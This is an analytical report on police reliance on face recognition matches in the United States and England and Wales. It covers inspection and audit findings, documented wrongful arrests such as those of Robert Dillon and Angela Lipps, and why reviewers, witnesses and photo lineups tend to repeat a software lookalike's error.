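The widest review of American police records is The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Reporters used government contracts, media reports and public records requests to find departments that use face recognition, then asked for records of cases where it had led to arrests.

| Stage of the review | Departments |
|---|---|
| Known to use face recognition | 75 |
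| Shared records of cases that led to arrests | 40 |
| Gave enough detail to show whether officers sought corroboration | 23 |
| Had arrested somebody without independent evidence | 15 |

The 15 departments were in 12 states, and most of the arrests broke the department's own rules. In several cases, officers relied only on their own view that two photographs showed the same person, or showed the suspect's photograph to witnesses. Both methods depend on the face, so neither corroborates the software's result. Police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one report, and wrote in another that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a thief.

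Fifteen out of 23 is 65%, but that is a share of departments, not of arrests. A department that made one such arrest counts the same as a department that never looks for other evidence. The rate per arrest therefore depends on how many face recognition arrests each department made. If they all made the same number and had the same failure rate, either of these would produce the 65%:

10 arrests per department, 10% of them uncorroborated: 1 − 0.90^10 ≈ 65%

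100 arrests per department, about 1% of them uncorroborated: 1 − 0.9895^100 ≈ 65%

The departments without usable records add more uncertainty. The share would fall to 15 out of 75, or 20%, if none of those 52 had made an uncorroborated arrest, and rise to 67 out of 75, or 89%, if all of them had. The 75 are also a small and unrepresentative group. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition software, told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its tools.

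The true share could be higher or lower than the reported one. Departments that keep detailed records may also be more careful about evidence, in which case the true share is higher. But reporters may have found some departments because a bad case had already made the news. Officers may also have found other evidence and left it out of the file. Some departments denied arresting people on a match alone but gave the reporters no documents to support this.

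Police can arrest the right person without corroborating evidence. In Florence, Kentucky, they made arrests without independent corroboration in four cases. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when The Washington Post published its review. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said that officers must be allowed to use common sense, but the face-matching experiments show that common sense is a poor safeguard against a close lookalike.

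Training and written rules don't always help either. St Louis County police train officers to find independent evidence, a spokeswoman told the reporters, and a supervisor must review any case in which face recognition helps lead to an arrest. Yet a detective in the county built a case against an innocent man from a face recognition result and a badly run photo lineup, though the training and review may not have been in place at the time.

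### What did inspectors find in England and Wales?

In November 2025, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned an inspection of retrospective searches. In March and April 2026, inspectors visited the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, and seven police forces: the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026.

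Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. That phrase could cover an arrest, a needless interview or a search of someone's home. Biometric Update reports that investigators did not always corroborate matches before they acted. This failure seems to have been more common but less serious, since some of them would have had the right person anyway.

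"A small number" is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the inspectors examined. Three bad cases out of 30 would be alarming, while three out of 600 would suggest that most investigators follow the rule. The seven forces may not be typical either; many others may have nothing like Cheshire's double checks, for example.

Even a low failure rate could affect many people, because police run so many searches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) attributes to the inspectorate a figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. CaraComp sells face comparison software, and its total is slightly lower than the "more than 300,000" in other coverage, so the numbers are best treated as approximate. Suppose that police acted without other evidence after one in every thousand of the searches that returned somebody:

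291,341 × 74% ≈ 216,000 searches with a possible match

216,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 216 people a year

The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and the real rate could be several times higher or lower. An inspection of seven forces could easily find only a handful of such cases.

HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that experienced investigators generally knew the technology's limits and the need to corroborate a match, while less experienced ones often had a weaker understanding. Inspectors also found that some investigators didn't know that a match is intelligence and not evidence, and that investigators didn't always get the training and support they needed to understand what the searches can and can't do.

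Biometric Update reports that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches, so those who receive the most leads per person may know the least about how to check them. Most of the guidance and training is for the staff who operate the national database, not for the investigators who decide what to do with a match.

The inspection couldn't show how often matches were right. Forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used the searches or what the searches added to investigations. Two forces made over 25,000 requests each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand. Inspectors singled out West Yorkshire Police for its case management software, which lets the force track and analyse its searches.

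For the same reason, inspectors couldn't say with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. A force that doesn't link its searches to what happened to the suspects can arrest innocent people after bad matches and still have no record of a pattern.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch gives a harsher account of the inspection, saying that police "aren't even logging" their searches and that some officers treat the software's scores as entirely accurate. The first claim seems too broad, because the inspectorate could count each force's requests and the coverage describes records as inconsistent rather than absent. The more serious gap is in what police record after the search.

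### Do the people who run searches know the rule?

The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users on or around the same day as the inspection. According to Biometric Update, 779 users took part, 13% of those eligible. Roughly a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, which it does not. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

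A wrong answer on the survey doesn't mean that the person would make a wrongful arrest. Someone who thinks a match counts as evidence may still look for fingerprints, and many of these users only pass a candidate to an investigator. The training figure also doesn't show that those users are untrained, because it would include someone who took a thorough course 18 months ago. But the database's users get most of the available training, so if a third of them don't know the legal status of a match, investigators are probably no better informed.

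The low response rate is a bigger problem than the number of people who answered. If the 779 were a random sample, the result would be accurate to within about three percentage points. But the other 87% of users may differ from them, and in principle they could change the result almost completely:

All the non-respondents know the answer: 13% × 1/3 ≈ 4% of all users are wrong or unsure

None of the non-respondents know the answer: 4% + 87% = 91% of all users are wrong or unsure

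Neither extreme is plausible. People who answer a survey about face recognition are probably more interested in it than their colleagues and may know more about it, in which case a third is an underestimate. The figure could instead be too high if users who felt badly trained were more eager to reply. The busiest users may also have been the least likely to answer, so the survey may be least reliable for the people whose haste this report examines.

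In the survey, around 260 people with access to the database were wrong or unsure about a basic legal point. That is enough to justify better training, whatever the non-respondents know, but we can't infer from it how common the problem is.

### Does anyone check the searches afterwards?

Every force in England and Wales is supposed to audit 1% of its retrospective search records. LBC gives the National Police Chiefs' Council's figures, which inspectors cited, on how many forces did so:

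| What the force did | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who couldn't access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Of the 43 forces, two did what the audit required and another ten did more. The other 31 either didn't carry out the audit or didn't show that they had. Some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have done the work and failed to report it.

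The requirement would take little staff time. A force that runs 25,000 searches a year has to check 250 records. At an assumed 20 minutes each, that would take one person about 83 hours, or a little over two working weeks. A force that runs 1,000 searches a year has to check ten, which one person could do in an afternoon.

An audit that small would also miss many mishandled searches. If a force mishandled one search in every hundred, a random sample of ten records would have a 90% chance of containing none of them. An auditor who sees only the database record may learn what the user searched for, but not whether the investigator later found other evidence.

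Audits can still catch bad searches. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage of the inspection, auditors found that some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. An investigator who sees only the resulting name may not realise how poor the picture was.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also examined the searches in five audits, described in its August 2026 report *Facial recognition in policing*. One audit covered South Wales and Gwent jointly, and the other four covered Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. ICO staff reviewed policies, interviewed people, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. The forces accepted 93 of the 107 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part.

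Compliance was generally better for live face recognition than for retrospective searches, which is a little surprising because live cameras give officers far less time. The reason may be that live cameras get far more public attention. A force expects questions when it parks a van of cameras in a shopping street, but nobody outside the force sees a search at a desk.

The ICO said forces urgently needed to improve senior oversight, staff training and staff's understanding of their roles. Forces also needed clearer records of what personal information they used, where it came from and who received it. The ICO had already raised training in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), where it also told forces to keep their policies up to date.

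In the latest round of audits, the regulator gave Greater Manchester Police only "limited" assurance for retrospective searches because the force had no policy for using the national database for them and hadn't defined who was responsible for what, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. West Yorkshire, the other force audited, got a "reasonable" rating for retrospective searches, and both forces got "reasonable" for live face recognition.

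These audits tested compliance with data protection law but didn't check whether investigators corroborated leads, so a force could pass and still arrest people on a match alone. The forces had also agreed to take part, and the Metropolitan Police, the largest user of face recognition in London, was still waiting for its audit in August. The Home Office has since promised an independent watchdog (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

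### Are staff shortages to blame?

Inexperience is the most plausible link between staffing and these failures. Less experienced investigators request more searches and understand them less well, and the two effects multiply. Take a force with 100 investigators, 30 of them inexperienced, which is close to the national share of officers with under five years' service. Suppose that the inexperienced ones receive twice as many leads and are three times as likely to act on one without corroboration:

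30 inexperienced investigators × 20 leads × 3% = 18 uncorroborated actions

70 experienced investigators × 10 leads × 1% = 7 uncorroborated actions

Fewer than a third of the investigators would then be responsible for 72% of the failures. Only the 30% comes from real data, and it describes all officers, not just investigators. But the example shows how a force could have a serious problem even if most of its investigators know and follow the rule.

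Inexperience doesn't necessarily indicate a shortage, though, because the recruitment drive that brought in so many new officers also increased the number of staff. A shortage could plausibly make inexperience more dangerous by leaving too few experienced detectives to supervise new ones, or by leaving a force unable to spare people for training. New investigators may also request more searches for reasons unrelated to staffing, such as dealing with more shop thefts, which cameras often record, or being more comfortable with the software.

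The inspection also suggests that investigators skip corroboration more from ignorance than from haste. Those who don't know that a match needs corroboration will skip it even when they have time, so fewer cases would not help them much, but an hour of training might. A lighter workload would most help investigators who know the rule but don't have time to follow it, and nobody has counted how many there are.

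Missing auditors are weaker evidence of a staff shortage. An overstretched force may well leave the post empty because nobody outside notices, but the minimum audit takes between an afternoon and a couple of weeks a year, so a force that doesn't do it has probably given it a low priority. An auditor's lack of access to the database and the lack of a policy in Greater Manchester are administrative failures, and fixing them wouldn't require many extra staff.

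None of the published findings described here includes a measure of workload. The inspectorate's announcement, the press coverage of its report and the Information Commissioner's statement don't mention caseloads. The Washington Post didn't compare the staffing of the 15 departments with that of the other eight. The inspectorate has found elsewhere that investigators have too many cases, but that doesn't show that the busiest investigators are the ones who skip the checks.

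Researchers could find out by taking a random sample of leads from face recognition searches and recording, for each one, what other evidence the investigator had before acting, how long they had been in the job and how many cases they had open that day. If workload affects corroboration, investigators with equal experience and training should corroborate leads less often when they have more cases. Most forces couldn't supply this information now. The inspectorate wants the police chiefs' council to decide by the end of 2027 what data forces must keep on their searches. The study would become possible if that data included corroboration and caseloads.

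## What went wrong in the known wrongful arrests?

In most of the known wrongful arrests, police either had evidence that they'd got the wrong person or could have found it in a few hours. The published accounts point to misplaced trust in the software, poor training and careless investigation. None of them clearly blames haste or a heavy workload, although they say very little about how busy the officers were.

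### How many cases are known?

In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, knew of at least seven people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on an incorrect face recognition result. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, who work for the group, listed 14 by name. By June the total was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). The group had added Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom police in Jacksonville, Florida, accused of selling a stolen car. Clare Garvie, who now works for the Policing Project, put the number at 16 or more in September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report.

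These counts include only cases that became public. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure when police or prosecutors use face recognition. Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 on fraud charges from Maryland. She didn't learn for years that a face recognition search had led police to her, according to The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’*. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail, or who is released after one night, may never find out.

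Cases also take a long time to become public. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon of Florida, gives the arrest date and the date of the first public reports for 12 other people on the list. In half of those cases, more than ten months passed between the two dates, and in Kimberlee Williams's case it was almost five years. The list is therefore probably still missing many wrongful arrests from the past year. It has grown partly because old cases became public, so its growth doesn't show that such arrests are becoming more common.

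The total also depends on which cases are counted. The 15 don't include Willie Lynch or Alain Vizcay Osorio. Jacksonville detectives arrested Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug deal. He says the software picked the wrong man, but he couldn't get the documents he needed to challenge the search. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. His arrest may have been one of the uncorroborated ones that reporters had already found in Florence.

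Osorio's lawsuit alleges that the detective relied solely on face recognition. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling doesn't settle what the detective did.

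The known wrongful arrests show which checks police skipped, and sometimes why. They can't show how often checks fail, because when an investigator rules out a candidate, for example by phoning his employer, nobody arrests him and he never appears on a list of wrongful arrests.

### Which checks would have cleared these people?

The table compares seven of the American cases with a British one. The effort is a rough estimate of staff time and excludes the wait for an answer, which could be days or weeks for phone or payment records. A dash means the ACLU's summary of the case doesn't give this information. The entries for Dillon and Lipps rest largely on allegations in pending lawsuits.

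| Person and arrest | Probe image | How police settled on them | Check that could have cleared them | Effort | Haste or workload in the cited accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, January 2020 | Poor still from a shop | Examiner picked him from hundreds of faces, then a photo lineup | Where he was at the time | A few hours | None, but police admitted "sloppy" work |
| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis, August 2021 | Blurred, with a hood and mask | Detective chose him from several candidates, then a photo lineup | Rejecting the probe as unusable | Minutes | None, but a judge called a detective "over zealous" |
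| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, February 2023 | – | Photo lineup | Whether the suspect looked eight months pregnant | Minutes | None |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, August 2024 | Phone photographs of a screen | "93% match", then a photo lineup | Work records, or payment records for the suspect's meal | A few hours | None |
| Trevis Williams, New York, April 2025 | – | – | The suspect's height and weight | Minutes | None |
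| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, July 2025 | Photograph on a fake identity card | Detective relied on the match | Bank records placing her in Tennessee | A few hours | None, but the police chief admitted errors |
| Alvi Choudhury, Southampton, January 2026 | CCTV still | Officers thought he looked like the suspect | A second look at the still, or his work meetings | Under an hour | None |
| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina, early 2026 | Car park video and a fake identity card | "85% match", then photo lineups | Time sheets from his job | Under an hour | None |

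In several cases, looking at the person should have been enough to rule them out. Yu and Wessler report that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and that Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms. Even an overworked officer has time to notice such differences, so lack of time is a poor explanation for these arrests.

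Distance should also have helped police rule out suspects, because it is easy to check whether someone was hundreds of miles away at work. At least five of the 15 lived far from the crime, and Lipps was about 1,200 miles away. Three Maryland police departments charged Kimberlee Williams after a bank investigator sent them her name, and none of their reports mentions trying to find out where she had been. They had time to check, since the bank's tip reached the first department in March 2020 and she wasn't arrested until June 2021.

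The officers who charged her had compared her photograph with the bank's pictures. "It's very obvious it's you," one of them told her. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, looked at the same pictures for The Washington Post and saw that the noses, eyes and moles differed. Two of the departments also cited her old convictions for cheque fraud, the kind of detail that swayed people in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

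Robert Williams's case shows how a trained reviewer can make a lookalike seem convincing. In a 2023 deposition, the Michigan examiner who picked him said she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips and cheeks. The software had selected him because he resembled the thief, so she would have learned more by looking for differences. Williams was driving home from work at the time of the theft, according to a 2021 news report copied unofficially on TechYes.

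Gatlin would have been harder to clear. Police first came to him eight months after two men had beaten a security guard at a railway station. He thought he had been at home with his family that day, but he couldn't prove it. An earlier investigation might have found evidence of an alibi that was gone by then. Police could still have checked the picture. The software's manual called for a high-quality image, but they had used a blurred one of a man in a hood and a surgical mask.

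The victim had a brain injury and told officers that he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph aside and pointed to another man, but chose Gatlin after a detective kept prompting him. The lead detective later agreed in court that this wasn't a reliable way to identify a suspect. Before he tried face recognition, he had studied the footage, visited homeless shelters and phoned the victim repeatedly. The software gave him a name after months of work had produced none, which may have made him more reluctant to drop Gatlin as a suspect. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

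### How did police come to arrest Robert Dillon?

Dillon's case is the best documented example of police skipping checks when they had plenty of time. Most of what follows comes from the ACLU complaint, so it is one side's account in a pending lawsuit.

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and phoned her mother, and he left. The next morning a police officer watched the security footage and attached to his report two photographs of the computer screen, apparently taken with his phone. The photographs were low-resolution, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned to one side.

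The footage also contained a better lead than the man's face. He had collected a meal without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through an app, which would normally leave a record of a phone number, an email address or payment details. The manager told police the man was a regular customer, so there might have been clearer footage of him from earlier visits. The complaint alleges that police never asked for the ordering and payment records or looked at older footage.

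The investigator who took over the case a week later searched local mugshots and the sex offender register but found nobody. On 27 November he sent pictures of the suspect to nearby forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search and replied on 15 December. According to the investigator's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". The sergeant allegedly didn't mention the poor image quality or the other candidates, and there is no sign that the investigator asked.

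The investigator phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, described a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and offered to cooperate. The investigator said he was convinced that Dillon was the man. The complaint alleges that the investigator did not record the call.

In January, police showed the restaurant manager a photo lineup that included Dillon. She picked him and said she was 100% sure, but she had been busy on the night and hadn't seen everything the man did. A lineup that includes the software's match can repeat the software's mistake. Police never showed the girl any photographs. Two days after the lineup, an analyst reported that number plate cameras hadn't recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county from 1 to 3 November.

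The case file has no entries from 19 January to 31 July 2024, when the investigator applied for a warrant. His application cited the 93% match and the lineup. It allegedly left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

Deputies arrested Dillon on 26 August, nearly ten months after the offence, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case in October, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*.

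A deadline can't explain this. The complaint describes police work on only about a dozen of the 298 days between the offence and the arrest, and the investigator could have asked for the payment records on any of the others. Workload is harder to rule out. An officer with too many cases could be expected to leave a file untouched for six months, and the complaint's account of the investigation doesn't give his caseload.

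Leaving the plate search out of the warrant application looks more like misplaced trust in the match than a lack of time. The investigator had already requested the search and received the result, and including it would have taken one sentence. If the allegations are true, he had found evidence against the match and it didn't change his mind.

Poor training could have contributed. The department's written policy calls face recognition results "strictly investigative leads" and tells officers to make their own decision about identity, but it doesn't explain what counts as corroboration. The ACLU argues that an officer could think a lineup was enough. It also alleges that no supervisor reviewed the match, the lineup or the application.

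### Can the software be right and the arrest still be wrong?

In Jacksonville, a man on a dating app sent two photographs to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The sheriff's office ran them through face recognition software, which correctly identified the man pictured, a 38-year-old assistant manager at a supermarket. But a sex offender had copied the photographs from the manager's Facebook page, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, which cites the Florida Trib. Police jailed the manager. When he got bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them a baby. He also lost his job.

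The search showed who was in the photographs, but police needed to know who had sent them. More accurate software or a more skilful reviewer would not have prevented this arrest, because even a perfect comparison would have produced the same name. The app's account records might have shown who the sender was, or at least given police a reason to doubt that it was the supermarket manager.

Police in Miami made a similar mistake in July 2024, when they arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque cashed at a bank. The software correctly identified him as the man in the bank's security video, but the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch on the same day as the fraud. He spent three days in jail, although checking the time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake in minutes.

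The same thing may have happened to Angela Lipps. In spring 2025, a woman with fake identity cards stole from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran the photograph on one of the cards through face recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. Fargo's former police chief later admitted that officers had wrongly believed the software had also analysed the banks' security footage. He added that the person pictured on a fake card isn't necessarily the one who used it. His comments appear in Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian article based on ABC News reporting.

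If the card carried Lipps's own picture, the match may have been correct. Her lawsuit treats it as false and alleges that she didn't look like the woman in the footage, who lacked Lipps's neck tattoo. Whether or not the match was correct, the officers believed they had matched the thief's face when they had only matched the photo on the thief's identity card. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and by then she had lost her home and her car.

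### What if an officer has to decide on the spot?

In September 2023, security staff at a casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger because their face recognition system had flagged him as a man banned for falling asleep there. The police officer who responded was new to the job. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's.

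The officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and use fingerprints to establish his identity. The officer replied that he suspected a conspiracy involving somebody at the state's motor vehicle department, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs.

Of the cases here, this one is most like the live alerts in London, because the officer had to decide what to do with a man standing in front of him. But he had time to read the documents and ask for advice. He made the right check, then explained away the result. A local newspaper reported that the casino's software had rated the match as 100% certain, though no face recognition system can be certain of a match.

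The officer said in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that he had needed corroboration. He also said that Reno police normally accepted matches from reputable businesses, and that he had made possibly hundreds of similar arrests. Killinger alleges in the lawsuit that the police made thousands. The city's lawyers wrote that officers considered the casino's system "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects.

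The casino has settled, and a judge has allowed Killinger to sue the city over its training. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since taken up his case. The officer has attended a training session on face recognition and says he wouldn't make the same decision again. This suggests that ignorance was the cause, though someone facing a lawsuit has reasons to blame his training.

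### How do the police explain these arrests?

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said its detectives use all available resources and that it was "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor" in the Richardson case, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. The State Attorney's Office said the 85% match and two eyewitness identifications had given police probable cause, Action News Jax reported.

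This is true only in a narrow sense, because the two witnesses chose from photo lineups that included the software's candidate. Reason found no record of any other investigative step. Richardson's wife told Action News Jax that an officer had given the 85% match as the reason for the charge.

Time sheets showed that Richardson was at work in Charlotte when somebody sold the stolen car 400 miles away in Jacksonville. His lawyer gave the time sheets to the police, so investigators didn't have to spend time finding this evidence. Neither the police nor the prosecutors were satisfied with it, according to Atlanta Black Star. Richardson spent 86 days in jail, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Florida.

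The sheriff, T.K. Waters, had been stricter when discussing Dillon's case the year before. He said of any officer who brought him a face recognition match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

In Dillon's case, each agency has held another responsible. Jacksonville Beach police said that the decision to proceed with a warrant was solely the State Attorney's. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the state's shared face recognition database, said that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to find probable cause. Jacksonville Today (2026) reported that, on their lawyer's advice, Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment after Dillon sued. These replies suggest that nobody considered the final check their job.

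Thames Valley Police have given two explanations for arresting Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after their face recognition search linked him to a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. The force apologised for his distress but said the arrest was lawful and was based on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*. But in a letter to Choudhury, the force wrote that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", as quoted in Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

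Both explanations could be right, since biased software may have suggested Choudhury and the officers may then have thought they recognised him. The visual assessment can't have been very careful. Choudhury has a beard, and he says the clean-shaven suspect looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and smaller lips, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*. He was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, when he was the victim of an assault.

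Officers from another force, Hampshire, arrested Choudhury. He offered them evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report. They still held him for about ten hours, until Thames Valley officers came to question him. He says those officers laughed when he asked whether the picture looked anything like him. He is claiming damages for false imprisonment, among other things, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

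The officers who arrested Dillon and Lipps hadn't investigated their cases either. When Dillon protested, the deputy at his door said the case was "all Jacksonville". Officers who carry out another force's warrant may know nothing about the face recognition search behind it, so even an obvious alibi may come too late to prevent the arrest.

### Were the officers too busy?

None of the accounts cited here gives an officer's caseload. This omission is only weak evidence that workload didn't matter, because most of the accounts come from lawyers, campaigners and journalists who wanted to show what police did wrong. A police force also has little reason to tell a court that its detective was too busy to check an alibi.

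A few details suggest impatience. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. The judge in Gatlin's case thought a detective had been "over zealous" in trying to solve the crime. But police can be impatient even when they have enough time and few cases.

Mike Neville, the former Metropolitan Police detective, comes closest to blaming staffing. He told the New Statesman that police believe technology can raise standards and save manpower, and he called this arrogance. But he was describing a general attitude and didn't blame workload for Choudhury's arrest.

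Police in Fargo and West Fargo had the same face recognition match to Lipps. According to Lipps's lawsuit, West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nobody had corroborated the match, and one of their captains called face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort". Fargo's police got a warrant. In an earlier statement, Fargo's police said they had taken other investigative steps "independent of AI" before seeking charges, according to The Daily Record.

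Nobody has published the two forces' workloads, so Fargo's detectives may have been busier. But even if they were short of time, pursuing Lipps took more work than dropping the uncorroborated match, as West Fargo did. A force that drops a match doesn't have to apply for a warrant, bring a suspect from Tennessee or prepare eight felony charges.

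## How reliable is a decision that rests on a candidate list?

A lead from a candidate list could easily be wrong about half the time, so the decision to arrest depends heavily on other evidence. In most of the known wrongful arrests, police thought they had that evidence. A reviewer had chosen the candidate, a detective had agreed, and often a witness had picked the same person from a photo lineup. These checks could all fail together because everyone was judging the same resemblance.

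### Does a second look catch the first one's mistakes?

Two checks are independent if a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 innocent lookalikes and wrongly accepts 300. A colleague who also accepts 30% of lookalikes then checks those 300. If their mistakes are independent, the colleague accepts 90, and a third such reviewer would accept 27 of those.

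But some lookalikes are more convincing than others. Suppose instead that a third of the 1,000 are so close that anybody has an 80% chance of accepting them, and that the rest are so poor that the chance is only 5%. Each person working alone would still accept 300, but they would mostly be the same 300:

| People who must all accept the lookalike | Innocent people left if mistakes are independent | Innocent people left if some lookalikes fool most people |
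|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 300 |
| Two | 90 | 215 |
| Three | 27 | 171 |

The second person now stops 85 of the 300 mistakes instead of 210, even if nobody knows what the others decided. Hiding the reviewer's choice from a colleague removes the temptation to agree with it, but both still compare the same two photographs.

These numbers are invented, but computer programs do share mistakes in this way. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) trained ten versions of the same software separately, then searched for men whose photographs they had left out of the gallery, so every result was wrong. In a gallery of about 12,900 people, two versions put the same stranger first in 35% of searches, and all ten did so in about 6%. If each further version had a 35% chance of agreeing with the first, all ten would have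 agreed about once in 12,000 searches. Evidently, some strangers resembled the missing man closely enough for every version to rank them first. All ten were trained on the same pictures, so more varied programs might agree less often.

A witness who saw the offender has information that the reviewer lacks, but a lookalike can fool the witness too. Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, compares this with a false fingerprint match. After the Madrid bombing, a fingerprint wrongly led investigators to Brandon Mayfield instead of Ouhnane Daoud. Fingerprint searches don't select people who look alike, so someone who had seen Daoud could have caught the mistake. A face recognition search picks an innocent person because he looks like the offender, so a witness may make the same mistake as the search.

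Fitzgerald, a psychologist, also describes the case of Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man. One victim accused him on the street, and four others then picked him out of police lineups. If he looked like the real attacker, the four lineup identifications may have added little to the first accusation.

Sometimes the person who confirms a match never saw the offender, and so knows no more about the offender's face than the reviewer did. Fitzgerald notes that the security guard who picked Robert Williams from a lineup in Detroit hadn't witnessed the theft. According to Garvie (2023), the detective's only further step before police arrested Nijeer Parks was to compare the suspect's photograph with Parks's mugshot.

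Phone records are a much better check. Looking like the shop thief doesn't make a man's phone more likely to have been near the shop. But someone has to interpret the records, and an investigator who already believes the match may explain them away, as the police officer in Reno did with Jason Killinger's driving licence.

### What happens when the software's lookalike goes into a photo lineup?

Fillers in a lineup are supposed to protect an innocent suspect. With five fillers, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect only one time in six. But this protection weakens if the suspect looks more like the offender than the fillers do. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups with this flaw, and Argueta and colleagues list nine arrests in which a witness wrongly picked the software's candidate.

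Argueta and colleagues tested whether the problem gets worse as the gallery grows. They chose eight men from a collection of mugshots and searched for each man in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. They excluded his own pictures, so the top result from each gallery was an innocent lookalike. They put each lookalike in a lineup with five fillers, and put the man himself in a separate lineup with the same fillers. The fillers resembled him less closely, ranking 21st to 25th among the remaining faces in the 5,000-image gallery.

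The participants were 104 students, who each saw six lineups. Before each lineup, they studied a photograph of the man and sorted eight more pictures into those that showed him and those that didn't. They had to sort these correctly before they could continue. After a one-minute break, they saw the six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the man. They had no time limit and took about three minutes per lineup.

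| Who was in the lineup with the fillers | Picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence of those who picked somebody (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

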